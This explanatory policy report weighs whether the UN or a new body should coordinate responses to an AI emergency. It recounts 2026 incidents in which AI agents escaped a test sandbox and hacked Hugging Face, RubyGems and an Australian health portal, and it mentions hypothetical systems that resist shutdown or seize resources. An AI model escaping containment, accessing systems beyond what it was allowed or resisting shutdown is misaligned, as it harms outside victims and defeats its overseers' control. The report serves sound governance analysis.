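# Who should coordinate the international response to an AI emergency: the United Nations or a new body?

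## What counts as an AI emergency, and what does coordinating the response involve?

An AI emergency is an extraordinary event, known or credibly suspected to be caused by artificial intelligence (AI), that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any single state's capacity to cope. No international organisation is responsible for coordinating governments' responses to such an event. States have agreed on arrangements for some older hazards. The International Health Regulations allow the World Health Organization to declare a global health emergency, and treaties on nuclear accidents require a state to warn others quickly when radiation could cross borders. Whether the United Nations (UN) or a new body should coordinate the response to an AI emergency depends partly on what coordination involves and who holds the information and powers it requires.

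### Definition and range

The definition follows the one that the legal scholar Jon Truby proposed in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. It has three elements, all of which must hold: the development, use or malfunction of AI causes the event; the event risks severe cross-border harm; and no single country has the capacity to handle it. This threshold is far higher than that for an AI incident, which is any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. It is also well above the threshold for a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes a malfunction that leads to one person's death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a diagnostic system's error killed a patient in Lyon, that would be a serious incident but not an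 emergency, because the French authorities could deal with it.

Truby extends the first element to events in which AI is only a suspected cause, or one of several plausible causes. An AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and investigators might establish AI's role only later, if at all. If governments had to wait for proof, they could not act in the first critical hours. The wider rule would lead to false alarms, since AI could be involved in almost any large outage. To address this, Truby proposes including criteria for credible suspicion in a common set of triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that start a warning, a meeting or a declaration. The article does not specify the criteria. The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) also wants governments to fix trigger conditions before a crisis, and to give AI security institutes,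 the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal mandate to respond to one.

An AI emergency could start with malicious use, a malfunction or a systemic failure. Chatham House gives AI-enabled biological weapons as an example of malicious use. In a malfunction, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools, largely unsupervised) might break out of a test and disable hospital computers in several countries. In a systemic failure, there may be no single faulty model. Truby describes a morning on which card payments fail, ambulances drive to the wrong address and people no longer know which emergency broadcasts to trust.

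Response differs from prevention and regulation, although the three overlap. Prevention lowers the chance of a disaster, for instance by testing. Regulation imposes standing duties on companies and punishes breaches. Response begins when harm is under way or imminent, and it has to work within hours. Truby counts the AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the G7's Hiroshima process as prevention, and acknowledges that cybersecurity agencies already know how to patch servers and restore networks. Governments still lack a plan for making decisions together and keeping the public's trust while the cause of an emergency is uncertain. China has begun to develop one at the national level. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its standards body TC260 has adopted for AI the four-stage model (prevention, warning,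 response, recovery) long used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents.

### The tasks

A coordinating body receives warnings, convenes states and aligns their response, but it doesn't need to command anyone. Truby's playbook covers triggers and a severity scale, a global coordinator, shared reporting systems, crisis communication, and a list of containment measures, which limit harm already in progress. With help for weaker states and a final review included, the work divides into ten tasks, listed roughly in the order they arise.

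| Task | What it consists of | Who holds the information or power |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing the harm and suspecting AI | The company that runs the model; the victim |
| Notify | Sending a formal warning within a set time | The company, towards its regulator; a government, towards other governments |
| Classify severity | Placing the event on a scale, so that officials know when to escalate | Companies have the facts, governments judge the danger; no shared international scale exists |
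| Declare | Stating formally that an emergency exists | Each government at home; no international body for AI |
| Convene | Bringing officials and experts together within hours | Governments and the international bodies they belong to |
| Share technical findings | Passing on records of the event and the weaknesses behind it | Companies, victims' investigators, AI security institutes |
| Agree containment measures | Suspending an AI service, or moving infrastructure to manual control | The company, for its own model; a state, within its jurisdiction |
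| Inform the public | Sending messages that people can recognise as genuine | Governments and broadcasters |
| Help states without capacity | Lending experts, tools and computing power | The few states and companies with advanced AI |
| Review afterwards | Establishing what happened and what should change | The company holds the records; regulators, parliaments and outside experts can ask for them |

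Companies hold most of the information and states most of the legal power, so the whole sequence depends on companies notifying states, which few laws require. In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's deadlines are 15 days for a serious incident and two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how little they cover. Of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report, three require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this also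 demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can seldom know that before the investigation that a report is meant to prompt.

All these rules get a warning from a company to a regulator, but passing it on to another country is a separate step. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential reports with governments outside the EU once they have a confidentiality agreement. Some US state laws restrict what an agency may pass on. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, when users around the world misused the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised deepfakes, each country acted on its own timetable, and no diplomatic channel existed for a rapid joint response. The nearest equivalent, the 24-hour contact network of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, is only for law enforcement cooperation among the treaty's members.

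To contain an emergency, a company can switch off a model on its own servers, and a state can order it to do so, but neither can recall a model released for anyone to download. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* considers a system that is far more capable than people and resists shutdown. It argues that existing principles of international law, including the prevention of harm across borders, support coordinated action before such a crisis begins.

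### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended any of this and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had the earliest warnings but did not recognize what they meant. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found signs of a compromise and took the affected software offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

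Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. Its staff detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement agencies. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion. The staff did not know which model powered the agent. They tried to use commercial AI models to help with the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff had to run an openly downloadable model on their own machines.

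On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security team to suspicious activity inside the company. On 20 July the team got in touch again about Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had been unaware of the breach for a week, and that an attack on a bank or a hospital could have done far more harm in that time.

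What governments knew is harder to establish. Two days after the announcement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, could not determine whether OpenAI had told any US federal agency. The FBI declined to comment and the White House cyber office had not replied. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still writing to ask the company for a briefing. The European Commission seems to have heard earlier. A Commission official said the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it of incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article and so a weak source. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) is a firmer source for part of this account. It reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, the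 Commission unit that enforces the AI Act, of the Hugging Face break-in.

Lawyers disagree on whether the EU AI Act required the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If Küsters is right, the rules miss the most important cases, since the models a company tests internally are often more capable than those it sells.

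OpenAI's other reporting was patchy. Euractiv found that the company had not reported an episode in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers brought that episode to light. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the case of a German-language wiki that agents had taken over as a message board. Fortune wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case.

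### The Australian disclosure

Australia's case is more relevant to international coordination because the victim was a foreign government. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for figures on health spending and drug subsidies. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information.

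Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how news of the breach travelled, using documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of past agent runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message until a daily sweep of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Agency staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

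Even then, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September, according to the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and objected to both the delay and the manner of the notice. Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents.

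The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and a final 14 within the Australian government. A strict notification deadline would have shortened the second period, and a contact point staffed day and night, which Truby wants every country to name, would have shortened the third. Neither would have shortened the first and longest period, when OpenAI itself did not know what had happened.

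### Tasks that no one performed

Neither case was an emergency by Truby's definition. AI caused both, but the harm was modest and the organisations involved could contain it. Several of the ten tasks were still done, mostly by companies. OpenAI stopped the cyber tests on 20 July and had stopped all work with the research model at issue by 25 July. Both companies published technical findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour, though at OpenAI's request and only for the week of 7 to 13 July. Public authorities acted later and separately. Australia opened an inquiry, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October. That investigation is regulatory enforcement, months after the response had ended.

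As far as the public record shows, no one classified either event on a shared scale, considered whether to declare an emergency, convened governments, secured their agreement on containment measures, or offered help to states that could not check their own systems. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), logs the July break-in as an incident caused by a malfunction, but the monitor has no role in responding.

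Little harm resulted, so it was no mistake that nobody declared an emergency. The lack of anyone to convene governments had a more tangible effect. When OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, a month after the break-in at the Medicare portal, no institution was responsible for asking the company, on behalf of all states, where else its agents had been. OpenAI might not have been able to answer at once, since its review had not yet found the Australian breach. But such an institution would have given it a standing reason to look, and somewhere to write other than a public inbox.

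Four arrangements could take on this work. The UN option, which Truby favours, would place emergency coordination inside the UN system, under existing or slightly extended mandates. A new body would be an international organisation that states create for AI, whether or not they later link it to the UN. An alliance-based framework, such as the G7 or a US-led forum, would admit only allied or like-minded states. A bilateral channel would be a direct line between the United States and China for urgent messages about AI incidents.

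## Why would rival powers need a shared body and not just a direct line?

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. If it works, the two leading AI powers can warn each other without going through an international organisation, so supporters of a shared body have to name something that a direct line cannot do. They can point to four difficulties: an accident may look like an attack, the computers that have to be switched off may be in another country, third countries may be the victims or hold the evidence, and a government has little reason to believe its rival's denial. The risk of mistaking an accident for an attack is mostly a reason to have a fast line of some kind, but distrust of a rival's denials is a reason to have a third party.

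### Accidents that look like attacks

When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, it can leave much the same traces as a state's hackers would. Hugging Face's staff knew in July that an autonomous agent had attacked them, but they did not know whose model powered it. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the US government was behind the attack. US officials could not have told them at first, because OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

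Christopher LaRoche has warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could misread a technical event as an attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). LaRoche thinks this danger arises because Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or what the government receiving one should do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a military version of the problem in 2024. In its scenario, one of the thousands of autonomous systems that the United States intends to deploy malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, and US commanders want China's military to know that the machine's actions are unintended.

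A phone call is the right tool for that case because the US commanders know what has happened and may have only minutes, too little time for an investigator to get there. A shared body would help only if the Chinese officers did not believe the call or the Americans did not know what had gone wrong.

### Where the computers are

To stop an AI system, somebody needs physical or legal control of the machines it runs on. A government can order a data centre on its own soil to cut off a customer, but it cannot give that order abroad. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) mentions that some members of Congress want tough limits on who can use American technology in third-country data centres. Suppose a Chinese company's agent ran out of control on American chips in Malaysia. Washington and Beijing might agree within the hour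 to stop it, but the data centre's operator or a Malaysian authority would have to do so, and a direct line between the two capitals would include neither of them.

An AI emergency is harder to contain when anyone can download the model, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are of this kind. If a dangerous version spread, containment would mean asking dozens of governments to find the copies or protect the systems under attack. The two powers could telephone each government in turn, but a body with a staffed contact point in every member state could reach all of them with one message.

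This argument is more about membership than trust. A well-kept list of contacts would meet most of the need, and nobody on it would have to accept the organisation's judgement about who was to blame.

### Third countries as victims and witnesses

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal involved an American company and an Australian victim, so a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have covered it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a September news report, nonetheless lists the breach among the incidents that prompted concern before the two presidents met.

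Third countries also hold evidence. An investigator reconstructing the Medicare case would need both the portal's records, which show what the agent reached, and OpenAI's record of the run, which shows what task the agent had and what it tried. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer each had only part of the evidence until they shared it. Governments that distrust each other would find sharing harder, particularly if they had no recognised place to send their evidence.

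In another *Lawfare* scenario, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced system, which has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and to seek access to systems linked with critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to avert a catastrophe. *Lawfare* uses this scenario to argue for a US–China hotline, but it is at least as good a reason for a wider one, because the government with legal power over the laboratory is not on the call.

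### Illustration: what a denial is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate why a rival's word and an outsider's finding carry different weight.

A state suffers a serious disruption. It puts the chance that its rival attacked it at 30%, and the chance of an accident at 70%. The rival denies an attack. An innocent rival would always do so, and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time. In 1,000 such cases there would be 300 attacks, 285 of them followed by a denial, and 700 accidents, all followed by a denial. So 285 of the 985 denials would come from guilty states:

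P(attack | denial) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1.00) ≈ 0.29

The denial has lowered the estimate only from 30% to 29%. The rival may be telling the truth, but it would have said almost exactly the same thing if it were lying.

Now suppose that an investigator who is right 90% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, examines the case and finds an accident. Of the 300 attacks, the investigator would wrongly call 30 accidents. Of the 700 accidents, the investigator would recognise 630:

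P(attack | finding of accident) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.045

The estimate falls to about 4.5%. A government that would retaliate at, say, 25% would hold back after the finding but not after the denial. The finding lowers the estimate only because the investigator might have reached the opposite one, which would have raised it to 79%, so an organisation that would never blame a great power could not reassure anyone.

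A good objection is that a government could back up its denial with evidence. It could send the agent's logs down the direct line or let the victim's specialists question the engineers. A guilty state would find either much harder to fake, so such a denial would be far more credible than the one in the example, and no third party would be necessary.

However, the same records could expose a model's weaknesses, a company's secrets or a state's own hacking methods, and a government would be least willing to show these to a rival. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment supports closer talks, but in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) he argues that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology. An innocent government may therefore withhold the records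 that would clear it. An intermediary could examine them in confidence and publish only its conclusion. This is the only service in this section that a direct line cannot provide even in principle, and the case for a trusted body rests mainly on it.

### What "trusted" requires

The 4.5% figure applies only if the state trusts the investigator's honesty and skill. Suppose instead that it sees a 20% chance that the rival secretly controls the investigator, who would then report an accident whatever the truth. The chance of an "accident" finding after an attack then rises from 10% to 28% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), and after a real accident it is 92%. Given an "accident" finding, the state would now put the chance of an attack at about 12%. Other doubts weaken the finding in a similar way.

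| What the state believes about the investigator | Chance of an attack after a finding of "accident" |
|---|---|
| Honest, right 90% of the time, sees the real records | 4.5% |
| As above, but with a 20% chance that the rival controls the result | 12% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance that the rival controls the result | 20% |
| Honest and sees the real records, but right only 60% of the time | 22% |
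| Honest and right 90% of the time on genuine records, but a guilty rival could pass off doctored ones half the time | 19% |
| Under the rival's control for certain | 30% |

A trusted body needs independence, competence and access, and a serious failure in any one removes most of the benefit. Independence depends on who appoints and pays the investigators. Both rivals have to accept the arrangement, since the accused state must let the investigators in and the injured state must believe their findings. Competent investigators are scarce because many of the people who can interpret an agent's behaviour work for AI companies. Access matters because even skilled outsiders may see only what a company chooses to show them, as in the one-week review that METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI's request.

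Investigators would have the most trouble getting access from a great power. A refusal would be evidence of guilt, but its strength depends on how often innocent states refuse too. If guilty rivals refused 80% of the time and innocent ones 20%, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 30% to 63%. If innocent rivals refused 60% of the time, to protect secrets, it would rise only to 36%. If states agreed on terms of access before any crisis, including how investigators would protect secrets, an innocent government would have fewer reasons to refuse.

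None of this helps in the first hour, because investigating logs takes days at best. Until then, the two governments would have only each other's word to go on, and they would still need a way to communicate.

### The US–China talks, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but achieved little.

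Explanations of that failure differ, but in all of them the two sides came to discuss different things. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side, describing the channel as the work of generalist diplomats and White House security staff, with no institution behind it that had both technical capacity and authority over advanced models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology and planning agencies took part in supporting roles, and that Beijing treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations.

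In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society analysis, written before the September 2026 agreement, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The statement also gave neither government a way to check the other's conduct.

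The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and more than two years passed without official talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found this gap remarkable given the number of incidents involving advanced AI.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", but The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that the two governments signed nothing. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington issued no similar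 statement at the time, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Bessent became the American lead. In July the analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The meeting went somewhat further. After talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that Washington hoped to discuss protocols for runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first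 dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi endorsed the channel in Washington five days later.

### What the two governments published

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' texts. They match closely, with two differences.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
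| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Trigger, operator, response time | Not specified | Not specified |

The difference in names is probably harmless, but an official deciding whether to send an alert would want the meaning settled. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Most people who work on AI, however, use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans. By that definition, an attack by agents like those that targeted Hugging Face would be an AI incident but not an SI incident.

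More important details are missing. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent said that each side should be able to notify the other swiftly, but gave no deadline. The published passages also don't explain how a government would learn of an incident in time to report it. Officials can report only what they know, and in both 2026 cases the company itself found out late.

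China and the U.S. also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The stray drone described in *Lawfare* might be a matter for that military line, and a laboratory's runaway agent might be one for the AI safety line. An attack of unknown origin on a power grid could fall under either.

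### The November meetings

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, alongside the direct line for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting the following week was to advance this work. China's public summary had not listed testing or human control as areas of work, and by 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue, EconoTimes wrote.

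Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what this meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator and so a weak source. The Chinese foreign ministry's account is consistent with this. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

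The leaders did meet, but as far as is known, their meeting added no operating rules to the channel. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session due that month. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next exchange as scheduled for November. Abiri welcomed the incident channel as a good first step, but observed that notification begins to work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

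### The case for narrow, bilateral talks

Supporters of the direct line argue that two governments can reach a limited agreement soon, and that a larger forum or a longer agenda would put even that at risk. They don't claim that the line does everything.

Singer wants the talks to cover only extreme risks, because both governments now recognise these dangers and neither can contain them alone. One sign of change since Geneva is that the Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to Anthropic's. Singer rejects any deal in which Washington would ease chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

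MacCarthy and Schonander go further and propose that the two governments not negotiate at all. Specialists from each would meet regularly and describe how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt what it found useful without waiting for the other. The talks would exclude export controls, access to American models and China's preference for open models, because any of these could turn a technical exchange into a negotiation. They consider Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase.

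Most of this concerns prevention. The only provision for an emergency is that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings when something urgent happens. Even that is hard to reconcile with the rule against negotiating, because an alert system needs an agreed threshold, and the two governments would have to negotiate a shared one.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep talking about shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in taking part. In a related paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy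 proposes a light but formal system for notification and information sharing, which it considers relatively achievable.

Events have so far supported that judgement. Trump opposes global rules on AI but has agreed to this channel, so Washington is more open to it than it has yet been to any worldwide body. A direct line also needs no vote and connects the two governments with authority over most of the leading laboratories. A shared body is unlikely to deliver the first warning of an accident in one of those laboratories any faster.

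A direct line is weak because it depends on the relationship it is meant to protect. Military communications between the United States and China had lapsed before Biden and Xi agreed to reopen them in 2023. Washington tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw those curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of a fragile détente. The first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks. If those talks collapsed, the AI channel might lapse too, when each government was more suspicious than usual of the other.

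### A channel without a process

The Asia Society analysis identifies a different weakness within the two governments, which it calls an expertise-authority gap. It argues that when leaders endorse talks but no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what follows, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of specialists in testing advanced models. Its agreements with AI companies are voluntary, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director have more power, but their offices were not designed to judge how a model behaves. The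 Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience with AI. In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the security services and the military all have some responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced models.

An alert sent over a direct line might reach an official who could neither judge it nor act on it. If Beijing reported a Chinese agent loose on American networks, someone at the US Treasury would have to find specialists to assess the claim, then an agency with the power to order a response, while the agent kept running. A rehearsed procedure could speed this up, but each government would first have to decide whom to involve.

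This is a weakness of the current bilateral channel, but not an argument for a shared body, which would have to contact the same divided agencies. A shared body could employ its own analysts to make up for some of the missing expertise, particularly in smaller countries, but it could not give an American or Chinese agency powers that its own government had withheld. The Asia Society paper predicts something in between, built over at least one to two years: contacts between technical bodies, political oversight, and a few narrow confidence-building measures.

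### Everyone else

A direct line between Washington and Beijing, however well staffed, would exclude Australia and every other country, even one that hosts the data centre, has a leading laboratory, or finds the first traces of an attack in its hospitals. Such a country would learn of a danger only if one of the two powers chose to pass the warning on. Both might prefer silence, since news of a flaw in a widely used model could embarrass its maker or help attackers. A third country would also have no part in judging whether an incident was an accident, even if it had suffered most of the harm.

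Several supporters of bilateral talks accept part of this argument. Singer writes that some of the most useful safeguards need worldwide adoption, and that the United States and China have to build the foundation first. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue could grow into a global network of specialist officials, as long as it never regulates anyone. They note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, leaves out China. Beijing also supports both routes. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for a central UN role in governing AI and in the same statement offered to continue the dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

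Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to build first. Starting with two countries is quicker and may be the only option Washington would accept. But until the arrangement includes other countries, they depend on an email from a company or the goodwill of a great power for warning. In the published passages on the new channel, neither power commits to telling them anything.

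## What do health, nuclear, financial and cyber emergencies teach about coordination?

Before treaties required governments to report epidemics and reactor accidents, other countries learned of them only if someone chose to pass on the news. Central banks and computer security teams help one another across borders mostly without being obliged to. All four systems have been through at least one major emergency, with very different results.

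### Health: the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO), a specialised agency of the UN, administers the International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties. Unusually, a new version binds every party that does not object by a deadline, so governments need not ratify it one by one. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003 showed that the old ones were outdated.

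When a national government receives a report of a serious or unusual outbreak, officials have 48 hours to assess it. They must ask whether the outbreak has a serious impact on health, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of the answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within another 24 hours, through a contact point that WHO can reach at any time. The government can therefore take up to three days to notify WHO.

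WHO can act on press reports or tips without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the state declines help in assessing the outbreak, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. The Director-General alone can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts, neither of which can veto the decision. But the recommendations that follow are not binding, and WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or penalise one that breaks the rules.

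The first steps in the COVID-19 pandemic went quickly. *COVID-19* (2023), a report that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response completed in May 2021, gives the chronology. On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown origin. WHO learned of it the next day through an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, an online monitoring service that had translated a Chinese news report, and its own office in China, which had seen a public bulletin. WHO asked for more information on 1 January and formal verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials gave it details of 44 cases. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

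The response then slowed. WHO needed China's agreement to visit Wuhan, and its first mission arrived only on 20 January. That day, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, 30 days after WHO first heard of the outbreak. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

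Most governments still did little, and the panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Many acted only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal meaning under the regulations. In the panel's view, governments had not understood the threat or known how to respond, and waiting had seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the danger was uncertain.

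The panel believes the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, about eight days before the declaration. Another 41 days passed before 11 March. A faster coordinating body could have removed the first delay but not the second, which depended on governments. The panel also faults WHO for waiting for evidence of human transmission instead of telling countries to assume it. Truby's proposal to act on credible suspicion that AI is the cause would apply the same precaution to an AI emergency.

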